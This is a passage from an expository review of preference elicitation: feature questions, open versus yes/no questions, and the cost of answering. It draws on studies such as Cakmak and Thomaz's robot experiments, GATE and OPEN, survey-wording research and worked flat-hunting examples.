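Teaching people how to judge had a stronger effect than rewording the question, but it was tiring. People who had learned to calculate the quality of decisions in one game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up the score. When the first group moved to another game, they did not use the method measurably more than untrained people did.

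## Asking which features matter

A comparison shows which of two flats a person prefers, but not why. If they choose a flat that is closer to work, larger and quieter than the other, any of these differences could explain the choice. A *feature question* asks about a property in general, such as whether size matters, rather than about a particular case.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, found that people ask four kinds of feature question. The last column of the table shows how common each kind was in the paper's first experiment.

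| Kind | What it asks | Flat-hunting example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this feature matter? | Does the floor matter? | 28% |
| Invariance | Must it have this value? | Must it be the ground floor? | 35% |
| Value test | May it have this value? | Could it be the fourth floor? | 27% |
| Value request | What values may it have? | Which floors would be all right? | 10% |

Two of these are everyday versions of questions on Angluin's list. "Must it be the ground floor?" is a superset question, because it asks whether the ground-floor flats include every flat the person would take. "Could it be the fourth floor?" is a disjointness question with the answers reversed. "Does the floor matter?" is not on the list. It asks whether the person would ever take one flat and refuse another that differs only in its floor.

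### Three features out of twenty

Suppose a website describes each flat by 20 features, and exactly three of them affect the person's verdict. There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three features. Ten yes/no answers can separate at most 1,024 possibilities, so the learner needs at least 11.

If a learner knows that three of 20 features matter, asking "Does this matter?" about one feature at a time takes up to 19 questions, and about 16 on average. A learner that doesn't know how many matter has to ask about all 20. Asking about groups takes fewer questions. The learner starts with "Do any of these ten matter?" and halves the group each time, finding each relevant feature in at most five questions and all three in at most 15.

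Finding out which features matter takes one question if the person can name them. This doesn't break the counting bound, because the question has 1,140 possible answers, rather than the two of a yes-or-no question.

Knowing the three features also shortens the rest of the search. If each feature is either present or absent, three features can combine in only eight ways, compared with 1,048,576 for all 20, so eight label questions are enough to learn the whole rule.

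### What people ask when they are learning

Cakmak and Thomaz suspected that people would find it easiest to answer the kinds of question they themselves ask, so they had 12 people learn four disguised household tasks. Making a sandwich became stacking coloured circles, and sorting laundry became putting blue objects into a yellow bin. The other two tasks copied the movements of adding salt and of scooping and pouring.

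For each task, participants watched two recorded demonstrations, which they could replay at any time. They had to ask at least three questions before trying the task themselves with the objects in new positions. They could ask anything except what the task was for.

People asked roughly 41 questions on average over the four tasks. Of these, 82% were feature questions and 14% were label questions, in which they asked the experimenter to judge an action. The other 4% were *demonstration questions*, which are requests for the teacher to show how something is done or give an example. People may have asked for so few demonstrations because they already had two to replay.

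Although the instructions encouraged every type of question, 81% had a yes/no form. The wording often showed which answer the person expected. One participant had already started moving with the other hand when they said, "I can use either hand, right?" In 59% of feature questions, people also pointed, gestured or used the objects. For example, one person held a block level while asking whether they could do the movement without tilting it.

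People also ask general questions in games. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) showed 40 people 18 partly uncovered boards from a one-player version of Battleship. For each board, players typed one question about the three hidden ships. They could ask anything answerable with a single piece of information, such as a number or a position.

Only 13% of the 605 usable questions were about the colour of a single square. Nearly half were about the size of the ships, such as "How many tiles is the blue ship?" Questions about single squares had an average information gain of 0.75 bits, compared with 1.26 bits for all other questions. The other questions had a less clear advantage when the team measured how much an answer would help a player colour in the remaining squares. A question about a single square would prevent 0.62 mistakes on average and any other question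 0.72, a difference that may be due to chance.

Demonstration questions made up only 8% of the total, but some, such as "What is the location of one purple tile?", were among the most informative. Demonstration questions are especially useful when few cases fit the rule. Locating a band of ten acceptable flats among 1,000 can take nearly 100 label questions, but only one demonstration question, "Show me one flat you would take".

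People were much better at recognising good questions than at inventing them. How often players asked a question correlated only weakly with its information gain (0.16). But when another 45 people ranked six ready-made questions for each board, their rankings matched the information gain closely (0.89). A designer who copies the questions people ask will therefore miss some of the best ones.

Choosing questions by information gain alone can instead produce questions that take too much work to answer. In *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), the same team gives the example of asking for the size of the red ship, plus ten times the size of the blue one, plus 100 times the size of the purple one. The digits of the answer would reveal all three sizes, but few people would want to work it out. The team's model of human questions therefore favours questions that are both short and informative.

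### Answering a robot's questions

In their second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. They demonstrated each skill twice by moving the robot's arm, then asked whether it had any questions. Simon asked two scripted questions about each skill:

- For cereal, it asked label questions. It made a pouring movement and asked, "Can I pour cereal like this?" One of the two movements tipped the box too early.
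- For salt, it asked demonstration questions. It moved its hand to an unusual starting position and asked the person to show it how to add salt from there.
- For the drink, it asked feature questions. It asked whether it should keep the bottle at a certain angle at the start, and whether it could pour from different heights.

| Type of question | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | People who found it smartest | People who found it easiest |
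|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

People chose feature questions as the smartest, and this preference was statistically significant, but the differences in ease were not. Feature questions took longer to answer than label questions, mainly because a few people didn't understand them and the experimenter had to repeat them. Without those cases, feature questions took an average of 4.1 seconds to answer. Label questions take longer to ask, though, because the robot has to perform the whole movement first.

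The experiment did not measure how much each type of question helps a robot learn, because Cakmak and Thomaz had not committed to a particular learning method. It also always paired each type with the same skill, so some of the differences between types may come from the skills.

Most people answered label and feature questions with a plain yes or no, even when that left something out. One wrote afterwards that their "yes" would only be right for a full box of cereal. Another could not answer yes or no to a question about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can also understand answers like "sometimes".

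A learner can combine different types of question. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova tested learners that had to recognise the objects needed to prepare or pack a lunch. Learners that asked once which features were useful, and otherwise asked for labels or demonstrations, did better than those that asked only for labels or only for demonstrations.

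### Adding a reason to a choice

A feature question can also follow a comparison. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their choice.

Their model of the second answer resembles the Bradley–Terry model. Each feature has a weight, which shows how much the person cares about it, and a gap, which is the difference between the two options on that feature. The probability that the person names a feature is proportional to e raised to the weight times the gap. (The full model also multiplies the exponent by a number that reflects how reliably people answer.)

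Suppose flat A beats flat B by 2 points on commute and 2 points on size. The learner thinks it equally likely that the person gives commute a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.2, or the reverse. In both cases, A is worth 2.4 more than B and the person picks it with probability 0.92, so their choice tells the learner nothing about the weights. But a person who cares mainly about commute would name it as the reason with probability

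e² / (e² + e^0.4) = 0.83,

while a person who cares mainly about size would do so with probability 0.17. If the person names commute, the probability that they care mainly about it rises from 50% to 83%. A comparison between a flat with a better commute and a larger flat could also have separated the two hypotheses, but the learner would have had to find such a pair.

Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten students, who each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. The learner worked out a driving style from each set of answers. When the students saw the two styles side by side in new situations, they chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

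In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently when they had to give a reason. In the fitted model, the chance of picking the better of two drives half a point apart rose from 69% to 94%. The feature questions may not account for the whole increase, because the learner that asked them also chose pairs that differed in only a few ways, which may have been easier to compare.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also drew conclusions from what people left out. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, the learner assumes that the other features didn't affect that choice. It can then swap the mushrooms' weights, for example, and assume that the person would still choose the same one. If the person mentions two of six features, swapping the other four in every combination turns one answer into 16 training examples.

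In the user study, 36 people in three groups of 12 each answered 30 questions about pairs of mushrooms. The first group only chose the better mushroom. The second also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and the third did both and described the important features in words. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when only a few features mattered.

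The second group had more trouble describing their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer than the group that only made comparisons. The third group did not differ significantly from the comparison group on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. However, it is odd that the third group reported less trouble than the second, since they had to do everything the second group did and more. With 12 people per group, the result may reflect who happened to be in each group.

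### Labelling words as well as documents

In text classification, the features are usually words, which people can judge quickly. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had eight people judge whether individual words would help to sort documents, for example into messages about baseball and messages about hockey. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 14.3 seconds for labelling a document.

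People recognised 65% of the 20 most useful words for each topic before they had seen any of the documents. A learner trained on 50 labelled documents found only 38%. One participant often confused articles about company earnings with articles about takeovers, but still picked out 14 of the 20 most useful words for recognising the earnings articles. To mark "shares" as useful, she only had to know that it was typical of one kind of article.

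The team then used the answers people had already given to simulate a learner that asked about ten words along with each document. The learner gave the words that people had marked as useful ten times the weight of the others. The table shows its accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Missed documents and false alarms both lower the score.

| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents |
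|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With seven documents, asking about words helped on every topic. But the words take time too. At the measured speeds, judging seven documents and the words that go with them takes four to five minutes, about as long as labelling 17 to 21 documents. The learner that received 22 labelled documents and no words did slightly better on four of the five topics. Words made a large difference only for Hurricane Mitch, a topic that a few distinctive words identify. (The people judged words one at a time, and Raghavan and colleagues expect that a list would be faster.)

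Asking about too many words can make a learner worse. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) simulated a teacher who labelled words, documents or both. In three of four collections, labelling 90 extra words improved accuracy much more than labelling 100 documents. In the fourth, a collection of Reuters news articles, the extra words made the learner worse. The simulated teacher had to label 100 words even when few were informative, and so linked "south" with company takeovers. Settles expects real people to stop when they run out of informative words, and built a tool that lets them switch freely between words and documents.

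### When people cannot say what matters

Feature questions require features that people understand. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) gave people a list of 84 features that a robot could measure while sorting groceries, from an object's volume to the positions of the robot's own joints. Ten people picked the useful features and another ten crossed out the useless ones. With only 12 training examples, the robot sorted groceries more accurately using the features people had picked than using features an algorithm had selected from the data. With 100 examples, the two sets of features worked about equally well. Picking useful features also worked better than crossing out useless ones.

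In a follow-up, 48 people picked features for three other tasks. For playing Pac-Man and steering a robot through a crowd, their choices largely matched the features that earlier research had found useful. They did not match for the third task, in which a firefighting robot has to tell fire from smoke in thermal images. The useful features for that task included the skewness of the pixel values, which means little to most people.

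Showing people a feature can help when its name would be hard to understand. Simon asked about the angle of the bottle by holding it at several angles, so nobody had to discuss rotation about an axis. Seeing real cases also helps. One of Raghavan and colleagues' participants did not mark "ct" as a useful word for recognising articles about earnings, and realised that it stood for "cents" only when reading the articles.

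Features that interact are harder to ask about, because whether one matters can depend on another. A flat-hunter may need a lift for a fourth-floor flat but not for a ground-floor one. If they have ground-floor flats in mind when the learner asks "Does a lift matter?", they may say no, and the learner will then ignore lifts for every flat. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming only that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to the choice at hand, not that it never matters. Their method still assumes that a preference is the sum of preferences about separate features. They acknowledge that this can fail, as when someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about the size, colour or bounce of balls in general.

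People may also be wrong about what drives their choices. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but prefer a more cautious one. In their simulations, random mistakes in the feature answers did little harm to learning. Even when the simulated person named features completely at random, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone.

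A consistent mistake is more harmful. Suppose the person in the earlier example chooses flats mainly by commute but believes that size matters most. Each time they name size as the reason, the learner becomes more confident in the wrong hypothesis. The probability it assigns to the correct hypothesis falls from 50% to 17% after one such answer and to 4% after a second. Peng and colleagues' study could not detect this problem because it gave participants a rule for scoring mushrooms, so they did not have to work out their own tastes.

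The learner can check a claim that a feature matters by asking about two cases that differ only in that feature. If the person would take one flat and refuse another that is identical except for its size, size matters. Confirming that a feature never matters is much harder, because it might matter only in combination with others. With 20 features, each present or absent, the learner would have to check 524,288 pairs to be certain about one of them. In practice it can test only a few pairs, preferably of cases like those the person is likely to face.

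## Open questions compared with yes/no questions

A flat-hunter with a dog could answer every question about rent, floors and lifts without mentioning the dog, because the learner has no feature for pets and never asks. "What do you need in a flat?" might bring it up at once. This is an *open question*, which the person answers in their own words, with no list of options. The case for asking open questions rests on four premises:

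1. An open answer can take many values.
2. It can therefore carry more than one bit, the most that a yes/no answer can carry.
3. It can name something missing from the hypothesis space.
4. The learner can interpret it.

An open question can have many possible answers. How much that helps the learner depends on how predictable the answers are, what people remember to mention and how well the learner understands what they say.

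### How much an open answer carries

Answers with many possible values can reduce the number of questions a learner needs. In a word game used in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026), the learner looks for a secret word on a list of 40. After each guess, it receives one of three colours for each of five letters, so there are up to 243 possible replies. A program that always made the most informative guess found the word in 2.29 guesses on average, including the correct one. With yes/no questions, identifying one of 40 equally likely words takes at least 5.4 questions on average.

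An open question yields less information when the learner can predict the answer. Suppose the learner asks someone what matters most in a flat, expects "the rent" with probability 0.9, and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among ten other answers. The answer then provides 0.80 bits on average, less than the 1 bit from a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Variety in wording doesn't make a reply more informative about what the person needs either. If eight needs are equally likely and people express each one in four equally common ways, the reply has 32 possible forms and an entropy of 5 bits. But 2 of those bits concern only the choice of words, which leaves 3 bits about the need.

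A learner therefore has to choose open questions as carefully as yes/no questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test with language models as the teachers. The learner had to identify the model from its one-word answers on subjects such as birds and desserts. With two answers to each question, the learner was right 81.1% of the time using ten selected questions and 67.5% using ten random ones. The advantage would probably be smaller for models outside the group used to select the questions.

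### What people mention and what they leave out

Information gain doesn't capture the value of hearing about the dog, because the learner calculates it over its existing hypotheses, and none of them involves pets. The learner's uncertainty may even rise when it hears about the dog, because it now has more hypotheses to tell apart. A learner that chooses questions by information gain alone will undervalue open questions whenever its hypothesis space is incomplete.

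To study how often a list of answers leaves out what people would have said, survey researchers ask one group an open question and a similar group a *closed question*, which comes with a list of answers to choose from. A yes/no question is a closed question with only two answers. Schuman and Presser's *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (2006), a data archive, covers more than 200 experiments from 34 surveys on the choice between open and closed questions and on related choices.

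In an experiment published in 1979, Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. The closed form of the question listed high income, job security, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Nearly 60% of the answers to the open form were not on that list, according to *Wiki surveys*, part of the online social research textbook Bit by Bit.

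The Pew Research Center found a similar gap after the November 2008 US presidential election, when it asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. QuestionPro, a survey software company, reports that 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% named it without one. Answers that were not on the list rose from 8% with the list to 43% without it. Most people evidently choose one of the listed options even if they would have said something else, so an "other" option does not make up for an incomplete list.

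The choice between open and closed questions can also affect conclusions about the link between opinions and education, as Schuman and Presser (1977) found in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*. In some other experiments, though, the two forms produced much the same ranking of answers.

When the two question forms give different results, Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, experiments usually can't identify the better form because there is no outside record of a person's opinions to check against. A learner, however, can test its conclusions against the person's later choices.

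Open questions have the opposite weakness to lists. People leave things out, because they recall less than they recognise. Kalton and Schuman describe surveys that list newspapers or television programmes and ask people which ones they looked at. People report more activity when they are given such a list. Some of the increase may be false, because people also misremember older events as recent, but a list clearly can remind them of things they would have left out. The flat-hunter may not think of a lift until they are looking at a fourth-floor flat. A learner should therefore not assume that something is unimportant because the person didn't mention it.

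A related worry is that open questions measure how well people express themselves. Geer (1988) found in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* that almost everyone in a set of political surveys answered the open questions, and that the few who skipped one seemed uninterested in that question rather than unable to answer it. A later experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), found that open answers on balance reflect people's important concerns.

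Open questions also have several practical advantages in survey research, according to *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025). They avoid unmanageably long lists of answer options, such as every occupation or consumer product, and they often measure knowledge more accurately.

### Interpreting the answer

Survey researchers mostly use closed questions. Geer says this is because open answers are harder and more expensive to code and analyse, not because they are a poorer guide to opinion. Language models remove much of that expense, since they can read thousands of answers and predict what each person would choose, but an answer can still mislead the learner.

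One reason is that people may misunderstand the question. Kalton and Schuman describe research in which interviewers asked 246 people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes. Only one of them knew how to work out a proportion. In the same research, many people asked about advertisements on a "weekday evening" thought that weekdays included Saturday, or even the whole weekend. An answer in the person's own words may reveal misunderstandings that a plain "yes" hides.

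A learner can also understand an answer and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Kwon, Lee and colleagues' *ProCompNav* (2026), a simulated robot looks for one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a building that contains several of them. One version of the robot asked open questions about the object and stopped when it found a good match. In one example, the user correctly replied that the cabinet was in a white bathroom, but this did not distinguish it from the other cabinets, and the robot chose a wrong one that seemed to fit.

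Another version first collected several candidates, then asked a yes/no question about a feature that only some of them had. It found the right object in 23.7% of 831 searches, with an average of 2.2 questions. A version that collected candidates in the same way but asked open questions about each one succeeded in 17.5%, with an average of 4.1 questions. Some of this difference probably comes from choosing questions that separate the candidates, which an open question such as "Which room is it in?" could also do. In 436 of the yes/no version's 634 failures, the right object was never among the candidates, so the questions did not cause most of its failures.

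Wrong answers reduced success more with yes/no questions than with open questions. When Kwon and colleagues reversed each yes/no answer with a probability of 20%, success fell from 23.7% to 17.1%, because a single wrong answer could make the robot permanently discard the right object. Changing one detail in open answers at the same rate lowered success only from 17.5% to 16.9%, since the rest of the description was still true. Wrong answers would probably have less effect on a learner that adjusted probabilities instead of discarding candidates.

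### Per question, per minute and per unit of effort

A language model played the user in these searches and answered open questions with long descriptions. Real people gave much shorter answers in a study by Kwon and colleagues, where 20 people saw pictures of five objects and each answered 27 open and 13 yes/no questions about them. Of the answers to open questions, 89.1% had at most three words, and the median was one word. (People answered in Korean, which often needs fewer separate words than English.) Experiments with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how much information people give when they answer open questions.

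The median open answer took 9.25 seconds and the median yes/no answer 2.69 seconds, so an open answer has to give 3.4 times as much information to be worth the extra time. If yes and no are equally likely, the open question needs about 11 equally likely answers to give as much information per second. The table applies these times to a few cases.

| Question | Bits per question | Bits per minute |
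|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, even chance | 1.00 | 22 |
| Yes/no, 10% chance of a yes | 0.47 | 10 |
| Open, one answer with probability 0.9 and ten with 0.01 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Open, eight equally likely answers | 3.00 | 19 |
| Open, 16 equally likely answers | 4.00 | 26 |

With eight equally likely answers, the open question yields three times as much information per question as the even yes/no question, but slightly less per minute. If each question interrupts the person and they need 20 seconds to return to what they were doing, the open question yields more per minute, about 6 bits compared with less than 3.

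All 20 people preferred the yes/no questions, but each person answered twice as many open questions, which may have influenced their choice. They were also describing a picture, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. The difference in effort is less clear when people answer questions about their own preferences.

### GATE: five minutes of questions from a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several ways of learning a person's preferences in a preregistered experiment. In their method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), a language model writes questions for a person and then uses the conversation to predict the person's judgements. GPT-4 did both jobs. Each of the 388 participants used one method on one of three subjects:

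- which online articles they would like to read, tested on 16 articles
- when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, tested on 28 situations
- which strings of text look like valid email addresses, tested on 54 strings.

One group labelled cases generated by GPT-4, such as an article about fusion cuisine. A second group answered yes/no questions it generated, such as whether they enjoyed reading about health and wellness, and a third answered open questions it generated, such as what their hobbies were and why they enjoyed them. For comparison, a fourth group described their preferences in writing without any questions. Two more groups labelled real articles, chosen either at random or to cover a variety of topics. Everyone had up to five minutes.

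| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 31 people | 31 | 19 |
| Yes/no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Labels for made-up cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Written description | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labels for random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Labels for varied articles | 31 | – | – |

After answering the questions, people judged the test cases themselves, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each one. The score is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no. The team calculated how much this score had improved after each minute of questions and took the area under the curve, which is larger for methods that learn quickly. Over five minutes, a method that gains 0.10 during the first minute and stays there has an area of 0.45, while one that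 climbs steadily to 0.10 by the end has an area of 0.25.

On the articles task, open questions did better by this measure than both written descriptions and labels for real articles. They also did better than written descriptions on email addresses, and about as well on stealing bread. Some of GATE's advantages over these baselines were statistically significant on articles and email addresses, but none were on stealing bread. All three kinds of GATE question improved on predictions made without any conversation, although for email addresses only the improvement from label questions was significant.

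Part of the advantage was speed, since fewer differences were significant when the team looked only at the scores after five minutes. The gains were also smaller, particularly for open questions, when measured by how well the predictions separated yes from no answers.

The experiment doesn't establish that open questions are better than yes/no questions, because the team tested each kind of GATE question against the baselines, not against the other kinds. People could also reply to yes/no questions however they liked. When GPT-4 asked one person whether to allow subdomains or special characters in email addresses, they allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. A form with only "yes" and "no" buttons would have lost most of that information.

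On a scale from 1 to 7, people generally rated answering questions as less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to label cases or answer yes/no questions. Writing a description is like answering a single, very broad open question, and people left out more than they realised. On the articles task, their average rating of how well they had covered their preferences fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

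Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's views. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after a GATE conversation with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were about the same, so the questions had not noticeably moved opinion in one direction. The comparison could not detect individual changes that cancelled out, because nobody judged the cases both before and after the conversation.

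Answering questions may also affect how carefully people check the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a car. Half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options, and received advice that matched their answers. They were more satisfied than the other half, but spent less time checking the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their stated requirements. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Because the same people received both the questions and the better-matched advice, the experiment can't separate their effects.

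### OPEN: comparisons with an explicit model

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, returned to the problem of recommending articles with a system called OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language). Despite its name, OPEN asks comparison questions, whose answers carry at most one bit each, like yes/no answers. The system works as follows:

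1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. A separate Bayesian model gives each feature a weight for how much the person cares about it. At first it is uncertain about all the weights, and most uncertain about those of the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The model considers comparisons between two options with two features each. There are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten, and so 990 possible comparisons. It picks the one with the highest information gain.
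4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question and makes up an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses an option, the model updates the weights using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the process starts again.

About 40 people tried each combination of questions and predictions. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. As in GATE, methods that became accurate quickly scored higher.

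When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions worked far better than comparisons chosen by either GPT-4 or the Bayesian model. But the best results came when the Bayesian model made predictions from OPEN's comparisons. The Bayesian model also did better with the comparisons it had chosen than with GPT-4's.

GATE and OPEN therefore don't contradict each other. GATE used GPT-4 for every prediction, and OPEN's results also favoured open questions when GPT-4 made the predictions. GPT-4 could use a statement such as "I like science, but not finance" directly. To learn as much from comparisons, it had to combine many choices into an estimate of how much each feature mattered, and it did this poorly. The Bayesian model does that calculation, but it can't process open answers. How much a learner gains from a question depends on both how much information the answer contains and how much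 of it the learner can use.

Handa and colleagues did not test open questions with Bayesian predictions, because their model could not use the answers. A system that turned open answers into evidence about the weights might do better than either method. It would still need other evidence about how much each feature matters, since people's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly.

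People found all the methods about equally demanding, so comparisons didn't clearly save effort. Some complained that GPT-4's open questions were repetitive or ignored what they had said. One wrote that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". The GATE team saw a similar problem with Mixtral, an open-weight model. After a person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral kept asking about it for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, it asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic world. Open questions like these can take up most of the five minutes without covering anything new.

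### Newer models and better-chosen questions

The versions of GPT-4 in these experiments are now several generations old. Newer models probably understand open answers better, but changing models can introduce new mistakes. When the GATE team repeated the predictions with GPT-4o, a later model, open questions still did significantly better than all the baselines on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

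The team attributes this to GPT-4o's greater sensitivity to inconsistent answers. In their example, a person said that an email address did not have to contain a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject. But the two answers don't conflict, because someone who doesn't require a full stop can still allow one. GPT-4o seems to have treated "not required" as "not allowed", so even a one-word answer can be hard to interpret.

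Like Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiment, *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) uses information gain to choose questions in ordinary language. Its learner starts with a list of candidate questions, uses a trained model to simulate possible answers to each one, and asks the question with the highest information gain. The same calculation works for open questions if the simulated answers resemble what people would really say, but Kwon and colleagues' one-word replies suggest that this isn't a safe assumption.

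*BED-LLM* (2025) presents a similar method that needs no extra training. It also notes that the calculated gain may not match how the language model's uncertainty changes after it reads the answer, so a question with a high calculated gain can still teach the model little.

Another approach is to train a language model to ask good questions itself. Li, Chang and Garcia trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to imitate a Bayesian program on three tasks. In the word game, the number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. In another task, the model asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommended one of 40 others. Its recommendation improved from 0.50 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the user's favourite of the films and 1 is the one they would like least. The best result reported for any language model on this test had been 0.16.

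In the film task, the model gathered useful answers by copying the program's questions, but it couldn't turn them into a good recommendation until the team also trained it to write down its estimate of the user's tastes after each answer. This agrees with the results from OPEN, where keeping explicit weights mattered more than the form of the question. The skill did not carry over to a kind of task the model had not trained on, and the experiment did not include open questions or real people.

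### An open question first, then yes/no checks

A learner can ask an open question first, then use yes/no questions to check the answer and fill the gaps. Suppose again that exactly three of 20 features matter to the flat-hunter. By halving groups of features, the learner can find all three in at most 15 yes/no questions, or about 40 seconds at the speeds Kwon and colleagues measured. If the learner first asks "What matters to you in a flat?" and the person names two of the three, it needs at most five yes/no questions to find the third, for a total of about 23 seconds.

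The open question still saves a little time if the person names only one of the three features, which brings the total to about 36 seconds. If they name none, it wastes about nine seconds. Questions about groups of features probably take longer to answer than questions about a picture, which would make the open question more worthwhile. The person may also name something outside the 20 features, such as the dog, which repeated halving would not have found.

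The order matters because a list suggests answers. If the learner starts by asking about rent, size and commute, the person may later repeat those topics instead of saying what they would have thought of on their own. A list after the open question can still remind them of things they forgot. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's book on survey questions similarly advises survey designers to start with open questions and test a lot.

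Wiki surveys, which Bit by Bit recommends, spread this process over many people. Each person chooses between answers already on the list and can add new ones, which later participants see. The list no longer depends only on what the designer thought of, and most people only have to make quick choices.

A third way to combine the forms is to ask a yes/no question but let people add to their answer, as GATE did. In the 2023 version of the GATE paper, these questions improved on written descriptions in every setting, although the difference was not statistically significant in the one about stealing bread. They are a good default when the learner has a specific question but may have missed an exception. For example, someone asked whether they would accept a flat without a lift can answer yes, but only on the ground floor.

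The evidence for asking an open question first is mostly indirect. It comes from the surveys in which lists left out common answers and those in which lists reminded people of things they had forgotten. None of them compared asking an open question followed by yes/no checks with spending the same amount of time on either form alone.

The yes/no checks should probably be about particular cases. "Would you take this third-floor flat, which has no lift?" makes the person consider a case where the learner's summary of their answer could be wrong. If the learner instead gives the summary and asks "Have I understood you correctly?", Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that people who feel understood may agree without looking closely.

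## What answering costs the person

Some questions take more effort to answer than others, but a limit of ten questions counts them all equally. The flat-hunter can say within seconds whether they would take flat 500, but may have to look for an old bill to answer a question about their heating costs. Either question is more annoying if it interrupts a phone call or is the fortieth that day. A count of questions therefore combines time, effort and annoyance, which researchers measure in different ways.

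| Cost | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds from question to answer | Getting back to other work afterwards |
| Mental effort | Ratings after the task | People's different standards for "demanding" |
| Interruption | Time until the person resumes the earlier task | Stress from working faster to catch up |
| Annoyance | Ratings, ignored questions, prompts switched off | Irritation that people politely hide |
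| Worse answers | Skipped questions, agreement between repeated answers | Mistakes that people repeat |

*Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list from 1977 by the survey researcher Bradburn: the length of an interview, the effort it takes, how often people are interviewed, and the stress it causes.

The best-known rating scale for effort is the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX). After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. The GATE experiment also measured mental demand.

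### Questions that take longer than others

Even questions of the same form can take very different amounts of time to answer. For example, a common labelling job is to mark each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and long sentences take longer to mark. A learner that picks the sentences with the most total uncertainty will tend to pick long ones, because they contain more words to be uncertain about.

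Suppose a 40-word sentence would give the learner 6 bits and take 80 seconds to mark, while a ten-word sentence would give 2 bits and take 20 seconds. The long sentence gives three times as much information per question, but the short one gives more per minute, 6 bits against 4.5.

Researchers who timed people at this job found that the best method of choosing sentences depended on how they measured effort. They used the timings to estimate how long each sentence would take. Choosing sentences well then took 77% fewer hours than choosing them at random to reach 96.5% accuracy. In another experiment, a learner that considered how long answers would take saved up to 54% of the labelling time. This works only if the learner can predict that time, which is easier for marking words than for a question such as "What do you need in a flat?"

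### Interrupting other work

A person who is busy with something else has to stop, answer and find their place again. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) tested the effect of such interruptions on 48 people, mostly German university students. Each played a human resources manager answering three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions about either human resources or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

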